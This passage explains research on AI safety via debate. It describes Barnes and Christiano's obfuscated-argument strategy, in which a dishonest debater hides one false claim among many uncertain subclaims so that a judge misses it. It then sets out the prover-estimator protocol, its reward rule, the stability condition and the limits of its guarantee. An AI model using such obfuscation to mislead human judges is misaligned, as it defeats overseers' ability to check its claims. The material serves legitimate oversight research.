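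Their recipe is easiest to follow in logic. Suppose that *F* is false and a debater wants to defend it. The debater picks some statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either side can tell, and makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. Since neither side knows whether *A* is true, the honest debater can only guess which claim is false. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim in the same way, with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 small claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time.

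The honest debater can say that a long, flawed argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct one, and the judge has no good way to tell the two situations apart. In some of the honest physics arguments, the judge would have had to be at least 99% sure of the small claims to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. They didn't measure how often judges fell for them, or systematically ask other experts to look for the flaws. Their work shows that the failure occurs in real debates, but not how common it is.

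If debaters can't be relied on to find a flaw, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check in full or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't change the conclusion. In complexity theory, debaters with unlimited computing power can settle far harder questions than a single written proof can. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, debate can settle only the problems in the class MA, which are those the simplest Merlin-Arthur protocol can handle.

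### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. It no longer has to find the flaw, only to give reasonable odds on where it might be. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for which subclaims are true.
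3. The rules compare these with the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of any mismatch.
4. The prover picks a subclaim to debate next, and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.

In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the prover's reward is:

reward = direction × (verdict − estimate)

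The direction is +1 if the prover's answer was "too low" and −1 if it was "too high". The verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's total reward.

Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 0.9, so its answers are consistent. If the prover picks a subclaim and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average it gains nothing. Saying "too high" works no better, so the obfuscated argument no longer helps the prover.

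Now suppose that the claim and all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest estimator can give the same answer as before. Since every subclaim is true, the honest prover answers "too low" and earns 0.1. The prover wins, but the estimator receives only a tenth of the full penalty for a completely false answer about the main claim. Another level of splitting would reduce the penalty to a hundredth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If an argument needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. If an argument claims that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do, someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

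Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round to offset the shrinking penalty for lying. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and 100,000 for ρ = 10, ignoring constants.

Under their main theorem, an honest prover with a stable argument that it fully understands earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. A prover that answers correctly on only a share *s* of questions can be held to about *s* times that amount, so lying lowers its average reward.

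### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. The proof builds the estimator by gradient descent on the true answers, which nobody has for hard questions. The estimator's size is modest only when each claim has few subclaims, because the bound contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten.

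The prover and the estimator must know much the same things. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving explains that a much stronger prover could use arguments the estimator can't defend against. The theorem also treats human judgment as the final truth. If people consistently misjudge some kinds of small claim, a prover could steer the debate towards those claims. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such weaknesses exist. Irving agrees in the same discussion that systematic human bias is a serious problem.

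To protect the judge, the stability condition makes the protocol reject all unstable arguments, including correct ones. A long mathematical proof is one example of an unstable argument, since a mistake in any step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker and reserving debate for questions that rest on many pieces of evidence.

Barnes doesn't think this solves the original problem of telling honest arguments of a certain kind from obfuscated ones, because the new protocol rules out both. Barnes also says it doesn't resolve the examples in the 2020 work. Three of the co-authors later found and repaired an error in the main theorem of an early version of the paper, and their repair included correcting the definition of stability.

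How much the restriction limits the method depends on how often true answers have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to experiments. The recent human studies can't settle it, because three short turns are too few for an argument with hundreds of steps. Irving also says that most follow-up experiments have been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes would like experiments to use well-trained judges who study each case closely, and to test whether they reach the right answer very reliably. By that standard, the judges' accuracy after debate, 70% and 58%, is still low.
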